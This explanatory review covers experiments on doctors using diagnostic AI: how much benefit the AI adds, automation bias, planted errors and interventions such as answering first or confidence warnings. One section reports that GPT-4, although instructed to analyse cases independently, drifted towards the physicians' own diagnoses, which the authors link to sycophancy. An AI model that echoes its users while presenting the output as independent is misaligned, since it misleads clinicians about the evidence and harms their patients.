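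The comparison also depends on how diagnoses are scored. A doctor who correctly diagnoses a disease but puts its probability at 70% scores lower than an AI that says 95%, although the patient might get the same treatment either way. When Campagner and colleagues counted right and wrong diagnoses instead, assisted clinicians beat the AI in three of their seven studies. Khosravi and Huo used data from papers published in 2024 and 2025, whose image-reading models are older than today's.

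### Too little weight on good advice

Doctors can waste an AI's advice by staying too close to their own first opinion. In an experiment with 227 radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, showing them the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that this was because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

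The AI was good enough to help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters. According to the summary, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and its probabilities were closer to the truth than those of 90% of the radiologists.

An invented example shows what too little weight does. Suppose that a doctor and an AI both estimate a quantity, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The doctor's average squared error is 4 and the AI's is 1. If the doctor moves a share w of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, the average squared error becomes:

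4(1 − w)² + w²

Suppose a doctor's estimates have a mean squared error of 4, the AI's have a mean squared error of 1, and their errors are uncorrelated. Moving any distance towards the AI's estimate reduces the doctor's error, but the doctor does better than the AI alone only by moving more than 60% of the way. A doctor who moves 30% of the way has an error of 2.05, about half the error without help and twice that of the AI alone.

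If the doctor is the stronger of the two, with an error of 1 against the AI's 4, and again moves 30% of the way towards the AI's estimate, the resulting error is 0.85, lower than either's alone. A fixed habit of favouring one's own judgment could therefore produce the reversal that Vaccaro's team found in 2024, even if strong and weak performers were equally poor at knowing when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, so this habit could have affected the results in most of them.

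In this example, giving the AI too little weight reduces the benefit but never removes it, so it cannot fully explain why the radiologists gained nothing on average. Their second mistake, treating shared evidence as independent, could explain the rest. Amin and colleagues used a model to show that this mistake can make a doctor less accurate with an informative AI than without it.

An average effect of zero can also combine gains in some cases with losses in others. Ramesh and colleagues report a ten-point reduction in error when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. The X-ray data that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed probably overlap with the data from this experiment, because the two sets of papers share an author, so the reanalysis shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

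Telling doctors to trust AI more would fix this problem only where the AI is reliable. In experiments where researchers planted errors in the AI's advice, doctors followed bad advice too.

### NOHARM and the advice doctors left out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison with a recent model, using a test of medical advice called NOHARM. The paper's latest version includes a randomised trial from April 2026. The test has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent electronically to specialists. The researchers changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. The cases are less tidy than textbook cases because the original questions often left things out or included distractions.

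For each case, the researchers drew up a long list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or telling the patient when to come back. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving an action rated 7 or higher out of the plan is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Actions rated in between count as uncertain.

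Errors further from the middle of the scale are more harmful. A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. Suppose a case calls for one action with a weight of 24, one with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1, for a total of 36. A plan with only the most important action covers 24 of the 36 points, or 67%, while a plan with only the other five actions covers 12, or 33%.

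This share is the plan's recall, R. Its precision, P, is the weighted share of its recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. The final score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A plan cannot score well by making only one safe recommendation or by listing every available test, since harmful recommendations lower its precision. An LLM matched the free-text plans to the experts' lists, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

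Wu and colleagues first tested AI systems without doctors. The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

The trial then asked 101 generalist physicians in the US to write plans for six cases each. Every physician worked under three conditions, with two cases in each:

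- conventional resources, including internet searches but no AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model under the test's short prompt at the time
- any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI tools

The order of the three conditions varied between physicians, so practice and fatigue would affect each condition about equally. Each physician was compared with themselves, so a few unusually strong or weak doctors could not easily distort the result.

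Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. But the gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. OpenAI has since released models stronger than GPT-5.4.

Many physicians hardly used the AI. The recorded conversations came from 72 of the 101 physicians and averaged only 1.8 physician messages per case. Those who used AI did considerably better than those who didn't, but this comparison wasn't randomised, and doctors may have consulted the AI on different kinds of cases. Sending more messages made no detectable difference.

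The transcripts show that much of the benefit was lost because physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. When the researchers added all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans, the combined plans scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or GPT-5.4's contributions to the conversations. The physicians had thought of useful things that the AI hadn't mentioned, so the two had complementary knowledge.

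This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the combined plans would beat the best AI working alone. The comparison used GPT-5.4 "as used" by the physicians, whose short questions may have gotten less useful answers than a full description of the case would have.

The combined plans kept everything the AI recommended and added the doctor's ideas, so the gain came from the doctor's additional suggestions, not from the authority to reject the AI's. This process suits a task where most serious errors are omissions, but it would be much riskier if the AI often recommended dangerous drugs.

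Doctors' knowledge can improve diagnoses even when doctors don't make the final decision. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the diagnoses of several people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors. Adding a single AI to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding people to a group of AIs. A hospital that wants this benefit would need to collect independent opinions and combine them by a rule, rather than show one doctor the AI's answer and let them decide.

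A second AI can also give a different opinion. Wu's team had models review and revise one another's plans, and found that this helped when a strong model made the final revision. Teams of models from different companies did better than one model reviewing its own work. Some combinations scored worse than the best single model, so a weak final reviewer, human or AI, can make good advice worse.

### What "AI alone" leaves out

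In these experiments, "AI alone" means that nobody changed the AI's answer. Before the AI answered, though, a patient had described the symptoms, a clinician had examined the patient and ordered tests, and somebody had written down the findings that seemed important. In Goh's trial, the researchers also replaced phrases in the cases that would give away the diagnosis with plainer descriptions. An AI that beats a doctor at interpreting such a summary might do worse if it had to get the information from a frightened or confused patient.

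How well test results apply to practice depends on the doctor's job. A radiology AI receives the same image in a test as it would in a hospital, so the evidence on X-rays transfers fairly directly. The same is true of electronic consultations, in which a specialist already gives advice from the record without meeting the patient. The comparison is much weaker for a doctor at the bedside, because the tests did not include touching a swollen abdomen or noticing that a patient is short of breath.

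Doctors may benefit more than AI from additional information. Brodeur told Digital Health Insights that the scores of the model and the physicians converged as more information became available during emergency cases. The model's advantage was largest at triage, when a quick decision matters but little is known. Even there, it worked from text and could not see the patient.

Scoring systems can favour the AI as well. Goh's graders gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does readily and a busy doctor may do in their head. In NOHARM, a plan could lose points for an action that it implied but didn't state. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not think to write down in an answer to a colleague. The experts rated only medical harm, so a doctor who skipped a marginally useful test to save the patient money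 got no credit.

The results are still useful despite these problems, because Wu's team gave the models and the physicians nearly identical instructions and graded them the same way. But the problems make it hard to convert a difference in scores into a number of patients harmed. A doctor who forgets a blood test in a written exercise cannot order it a week later, when the patient returns with the same complaint. In practice, doctors would correct some omissions this way, but others would harm patients before the next appointment.

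Doctors may also perform better in tests than they would in practice. Goh's participants spent a median of roughly nine minutes on each case, had no patients waiting, and knew their answers would be graded. Doctors who approve hundreds of AI outputs in a shift may check them less carefully. On the other hand, those who work with the same system for months may learn where it tends to fail. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)* argues that the discouraging average in Vaccaro's first analysis arose because researchers paid too little attention to human learning. A doctor who works through six cases in an hour has little chance to learn, especially if nobody tells them which answers were right.

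Trials in working clinics could settle some of this, but Strong and colleagues found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than outcomes for patients or health systems. A direct test would assign comparable patients to a doctor alone, a doctor using AI, or an AI whose decisions take effect, and follow their health. Hospitals would hesitate to run the AI-only arm for anything serious. They could instead record the AI's recommendation without showing it to the doctor, though this wouldn't reveal how patients would have fared if someone had acted on it.

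Average scores also provide little information about rare disasters. If an AI makes a catastrophic recommendation in one case out of 1,000, a test with 100 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none. None of the trials described here was large enough to show how often doctors would catch such an error.

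## Do doctors notice when the AI is wrong?

Doctors catch some of an AI's errors, but they also accept wrong answers in cases they would have got right alone. Most don't notice when a system starts to break down. Because a good system rarely makes mistakes, researchers usually plant errors in its advice and count how often doctors reject them.

### A failing heart-sound system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) tested what happens when an AI that doctors believe is reliable begins to fail. Each of 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, mainly by whether they heard a murmur. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but had edited its answers by hand. The AI was right about nine of the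 first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. Their first answers showed how well people did without the AI's help.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. Unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely explanations. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided, so they would have given more correct answers without it.

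In the last block, the AI was wrong about every recording. There were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they contradicted it. They did so 58% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than if they had guessed at random.

Few participants concluded that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned a decline in its reliability without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants who classified the recordings first grew less confident in their own unaided answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Having to answer first did not improve their final accuracy.

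The participants were less experienced than the word "physicians" in the paper suggests. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no detectable difference to the results, but the experiment included so few experienced doctors that it could easily have missed an effect.

The last block is also hard to interpret because it combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures. Participants saw a picture of each heart sound as they listened, and in this block the picture came from a different recording. The researchers meant the mismatch as an extra clue that something was badly wrong, but they caution that they cannot separate its effect from that of the advice. The mismatch probably did little harm by itself, since participants gave their unaided answers with the same pictures.

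### Why a decline is hard to see

A doctor who gets no feedback on which answers are right can notice a failing AI mainly by noticing that they disagree with it more often. Suppose a doctor working alone answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows how often the two would disagree, and how often the doctor would be right when they did.

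| AI accuracy | Disagreements in ten cases | Doctor right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

When the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, the doctor disagrees with it in about four of every ten cases. But even if the AI were still 96% accurate, about 17% of ten-case samples would contain four or more disagreements, so the doctor could reasonably attribute the change to chance. A hospital that pooled disagreements over thousands of cases would see the rise immediately.

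A doctor who believes the advertised accuracy also has good reason to defer to the AI. If the AI is right 96% of the time, the doctor is about six times as likely as the AI to be wrong when they disagree. The doctor should then change their answer and trust their own hearing less, which is roughly what the participants did. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suspect that the advertised figure led participants to question themselves rather than the AI.

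### Learning from patients' outcomes

Finding out what happened to patients should help doctors notice the AI's mistakes, since it gives them evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited doctors online and asked them to treat an invented disease with an unproven drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

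The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the recovery rates. The doctors rated the drug about correctly for patients with the discouraging label, but still withheld it from many who would have benefited.

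In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. Their first experiment supports this less strongly than it seems. The average doctor treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the unfavourable one. With groups this small, the two recovery rates would typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance, so each doctor had weak evidence that the labels were false.

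The second experiment is more troubling, because doctors left most patients with the unfavourable label untreated and could see that these patients recovered just as often. But even without an AI, people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, so the labels can explain only the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

These doctors had only a label and an outcome to judge by, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. In practice, a doctor would know the patient's history and could look up trials of the drug. But doctors rarely see outcomes this quickly, and a radiologist may never learn whether a patient had cancer.

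### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Experienced radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but still not well. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

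| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still graded over half of the mammograms wrongly. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images without a suggestion.

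A more recent experiment with a commercial AI tool did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases alone, then again with the tool six weeks later. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with it. The readers were probably not beginners, since *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, gives their median experience as 14 years.

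False alarms had the opposite effect. In cases where the tool marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without it to 39% with it. Six of the ten readers would have recalled one healthy woman for further tests after reading the mammogram alone, but only two would have with the tool, even though it had marked three areas. The marks carried suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers. False alarms can still mislead inexperienced readers, as *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found with brain scans.

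A doctor can look at a harmless spot the AI has marked and dismiss it, but a cancer the AI misses has no mark to draw the doctor's attention. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation only weakly. Readers looked at 0.44 points per second in cases where the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 when they read the same cases without the AI. The students in Skitka's study had a similar problem when their computer aid failed to announce an event.

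### Physicians trained to question AI

General training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't reliably protect doctors from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

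Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The score covered the physicians' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as their diagnoses. The first group named the correct diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

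The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. That estimate could be off if physicians who spotted an error then distrusted the sound recommendations too. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes people who never looked at the wrong advice.

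Twenty hours of training was not enough in this trial, but it may still have helped, because there were no untrained physicians for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than wrong advice harming the second. For example, if physicians without AI would have scored 78% on the same cases, good advice would have added about seven points and flawed advice would have taken away about five.

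### Automation bias or bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that results like these show how wrong information affects anyone's reasoning, rather than a particular tendency to trust machines. A physician would probably also do worse after reading a mistaken referral letter or a false laboratory result, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), treats "greater score disparities" between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the scores would also differ if physicians examined the AI's advice just as carefully as they examine a colleague's.

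Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving doctors the same wrong advice and telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced colleague. A third group would get no advice, to show how much harm the wrong advice did. The researchers would also need to record how thoroughly the doctors checked the advice. If doctors accepted it more often or checked it less when they thought it came from an AI, that would be evidence of automation bias. If they treated both sources alike, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

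In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, with written advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Wrong advice greatly reduced diagnostic accuracy, and labelling it as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists did rate the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, so a doctor who says they distrust AI may still follow it. Individual doctors varied a great deal. About 28% of the radiologists gave the correct diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% were wrong both times. Among the other physicians, 17% were right both times and 42% were wrong both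 times.

This supports the objection but isn't conclusive. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. The AI label may have made them more willing to follow the advice, but all of the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label would also make wrong advice more persuasive. Doctors' attitudes may also have changed since 2021, as AI systems have become far more capable.

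The explanation affects which remedy to choose, but a patient with a missed cancer is harmed either way. AI advice also reaches doctors differently from human advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas an AI can show them its answer first. An AI can also give an answer in every case, including those where the doctor would never have asked for help. Doctors may therefore encounter wrong advice from machines more often, even if they are no more likely to believe it than wrong advice from people.

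### An AI that is rarely wrong

When the AI makes few errors, even reviewers who accept most of them can do far better than they would alone. In Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, eight pathologists each examined tissue from 658 cases with and without an AI, at least four weeks apart, for a total of 5,264 pairs of readings. The researchers did not plant any errors, and the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, or 2.3%. The pathologists were 83.2% accurate alone and 91.7% accurate with the AI.

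In 93 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis was the same wrong answer. This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI but adopted its error. The table, calculated from the published counts, divides all the readings by who was right.

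| AI | Pathologist alone | Readings | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 |
| Right | Wrong | 797 | 473 |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 |

The pathologists could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They adopted the AI's correct answer in 59% of the readings they had gotten wrong alone, and its wrong answer in 35% of those they had gotten right. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same slide cannot explain much of the 35%, because pathologists switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 0.5% of readings when the AI's answer was also correct.

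Pathologists gained about 39 correct diagnoses by adopting a correct AI answer for every one they lost by adopting an AI error. Yet they did worse than the AI alone, which was 97.7% accurate. They corrected 22% of its errors and overturned 6.7% of its right answers, a ratio of 3.2. According to the formula for when review helps, the ratio would need to be about 43 for an AI this accurate. The final diagnosis was wrong in 344 readings where the AI was right, so undue scepticism reduced these pathologists' accuracy much more than undue trust did.

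The 120 readings in which the AI was wrong come from only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists, so they are weaker evidence than 120 separate cases would be. The results also varied by task. Pathologists adopted the AI's error in 11 of 24 readings when deciding whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, but in 22 of 24 when distinguishing two types of lung cancer. None of the 12 lost diagnoses involved telling benign tissue from malignant tissue.

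All of the AI's errors fell in the 242 cases where it was least confident, but the pathologists didn't see how confident it was. They had no way of knowing that they could have accepted its answers in the other 416 cases in this set without checking.

### Planted errors and rare errors

Experiments with planted errors exaggerate the total harm because they contain so many errors. Half of the AI's answers were wrong in the heart-sound experiment, and one group in Qazi's trial received wrong advice in half of its cases. If each error did as much damage as in that trial, an AI that was wrong in 2.3% of cases would lower the average score by about 0.6 points, compared with 14 in the trial.

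Researchers also often plant errors in cases that doctors would diagnose correctly alone, whereas the lung AI's errors came mostly in difficult cases. The unaided pathologists were wrong in 72% of the readings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% of all readings. A doctor who replaces their own wrong answer with the AI's doesn't make the diagnosis less accurate, but may become more confident in it.

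But doctors may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when those errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people reading medical images miss a larger share of disease as it becomes less common in the images they examine. He was talking about cancer screening, where about 0.4% of people have the disease, but the same effect could apply to an AI's mistakes, since a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

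The AI's rare errors are also hard to pick out because the doctor is usually wrong when the two disagree. In 831 readings in the lung trial, either the AI or the unaided pathologist was right, but not both. The pathologist was right in just 34 of these, or 4%. A pathologist who always deferred to the AI would have been right in the other 96%, but would have caught none of the AI's errors.

To test directly whether errors are harder to notice when they are rare, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same ten wrong AI answers, spread over 20 cases for one group and 500 for the other. The second group might well miss more of the ten. But even if those doctors checked nothing, the AI could mislead them in at most 2% of cases, because its other answers would be right.

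That limit holds only while the error rate stays low. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a sepsis model already in use at hospitals that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. If a hospital replaces a scanner and its AI misreads the new images, doctors could face dozens of errors within days from a system with an excellent record. The high error rates in these experiments resemble such a breakdown much more than normal use. But the participants in the heart-sound experiment had seen only ten answers, nine of them right, before the AI began to fail, while hospital doctors might have relied on their AI for years.

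## What helps doctors trust AI only when it is right?

Researchers have tried to improve doctors' use of AI by changing when they see its answer, by adding explanations or warnings, and by having hospitals track the system's performance. A useful remedy makes doctors follow correct advice more often, or wrong advice less often, without increasing the opposite error by as much. General scepticism doesn't achieve this. For example, a lecture on the dangers of AI might make doctors less willing to follow correct advice as well as wrong advice, which would make results worse if the AI is nearly always right, as it was in the lung study.

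### Who gives the first opinion

GPT-4 had barely helped physicians in Goh's trial. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better procedure could make it more useful. The researchers gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones Goh's team had used, and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to collaborate. One group of 27 physicians read the AI's analysis before forming their own. The other 43 first wrote down their answers using ordinary resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, after which they could revise those answers.

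The AI also combined the two analyses in a table of possible diagnoses. The table showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with short comments on the evidence for and against it. Physicians could question the AI about the table before submitting a final answer. Listing agreements and disagreements helps a busy reader see where to look, and makes it harder to overlook a good suggestion, as many physicians did in the NOHARM trial.

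Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% with the AI as second opinion and 85% with the AI as first opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which matches its median of 89.5%, but 87% is the fairer comparison because the physicians' figures are averages. The differences between the AI alone and the assisted physicians were not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 30 AI answers.

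The trial doesn't show how much the synthesis contributed, because no group used the same AI without it. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over Goh's trial, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI. About 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the second-opinion group, so some of that group's gain may have come from looking at each case twice.

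The order made little difference to the total score. But the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. Seeing the AI's answer first may make it more persuasive, which helps when the AI is usually right. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show whether the same order would do more harm when the AI is wrong.

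Some physicians did worse after consulting the AI. In the second-opinion group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Eleven of the 12 declines were one point on a four-point scale.

The AI's answers also drifted towards the physicians', even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician had written. In a check of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the AI had received the physician's answers, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. The check covered just two of the six written cases, but the difference is very large. Everett and colleagues connect this drift to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training that rewards the answers people like.

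This drift undermines the synthesis, because a diagnosis that the table credits to both parties may be the physician's own idea repeated by the AI. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a doctor who mistakes such repetition for independent evidence becomes overconfident. Telling the AI to ignore the physician's answers was not enough to prevent the problem, but software could do so by obtaining the AI's analysis in a separate conversation before passing on those answers.

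### Committing to an answer first

Making physicians answer before they see the AI's output is a form of cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues explain that a doctor who has to give an answer must examine the evidence and form a hypothesis, and so uses the AI's answer to update a considered judgment instead of as a starting point. Everett and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reported that such procedures can reduce overreliance on AI.

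The heart-sound experiment doesn't support the idea that cognitive forcing protects doctors when an AI breaks down. In the last block of recordings, when all of the AI's answers were wrong, participants who had classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This doesn't establish that cognitive forcing does harm, because the gap was only about 1.7 times its standard error, judging by the spread of scores in each group, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment.

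The participants who answered first abandoned many of their correct answers after seeing the AI's. Cognitive forcing makes a doctor think about the case, but it gives no information about who is right when the doctor and the AI disagree.

Doctors who answer first can also give the AI's advice too little weight, as the radiologists in the knee MRI study did. The effect of answering first probably depends on how much doctors already trust the system and themselves.

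The procedure also records what doctors would have decided alone. With that record and the correct diagnoses, a hospital can calculate how many errors its doctors fix and how many they add. But the procedure takes more time. Among participants in Everett's trial who followed the instructions, the second-opinion group spent about a minute and a half longer on each case than the first-opinion group.

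### Explanations

An explanation can help a doctor catch an AI's error if it contains something the doctor can check. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia because of a shadow in the lower right lung, a doctor can look there and reject the diagnosis if the lung is clear. But if the shadow is real and has another cause, the same explanation may make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations with systematically biased AI models. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate on written cases, and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. A visual explanation typically highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model, but the doctor still has to work out whether those parts support the recommendation.

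Language models can explain their answers in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step account of how GPT-4 reached its answer. The researchers left in the mistakes GPT-4 made and added none of their own.

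| What radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4's first choice | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors, but the last column offers little support for this conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. The benefit may have come mostly from radiologists accepting more of GPT-4's correct answers.

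GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help could have made the most difference.

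Radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses followed its first entry in most of the cases where that entry was wrong. This is surprising because doctors consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Some of the cases with a wrong first entry may have been harder, since GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when the explanation was wrong too.

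Doctors sometimes agree with a wrong AI because they would have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions and brief reasons in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. So about 70% of the agreement with wrong suggestions that doctors could see would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

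Links to sources are another kind of explanation, since they let the doctor check a claim against the literature. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an LLM that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the LLM was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their correct answer only 64.6% of the time. The pathologists in the lung study, who saw no citations, resisted wrong advice at almost the same rate. Every physician saw the citations, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without them.

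In a review of the wider research, Evans (2026) describes tests of AI explanations with health professionals as inconclusive about whether the explanations are useful and how they affect trust.

### Warnings about particular answers

Unlike a general course on AI, a warning can show doctors which answers to examine. Qazi's team had already found that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 physicians who also had AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

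The trial reminded physicians in the treatment group how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. It also showed them a confidence rating and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

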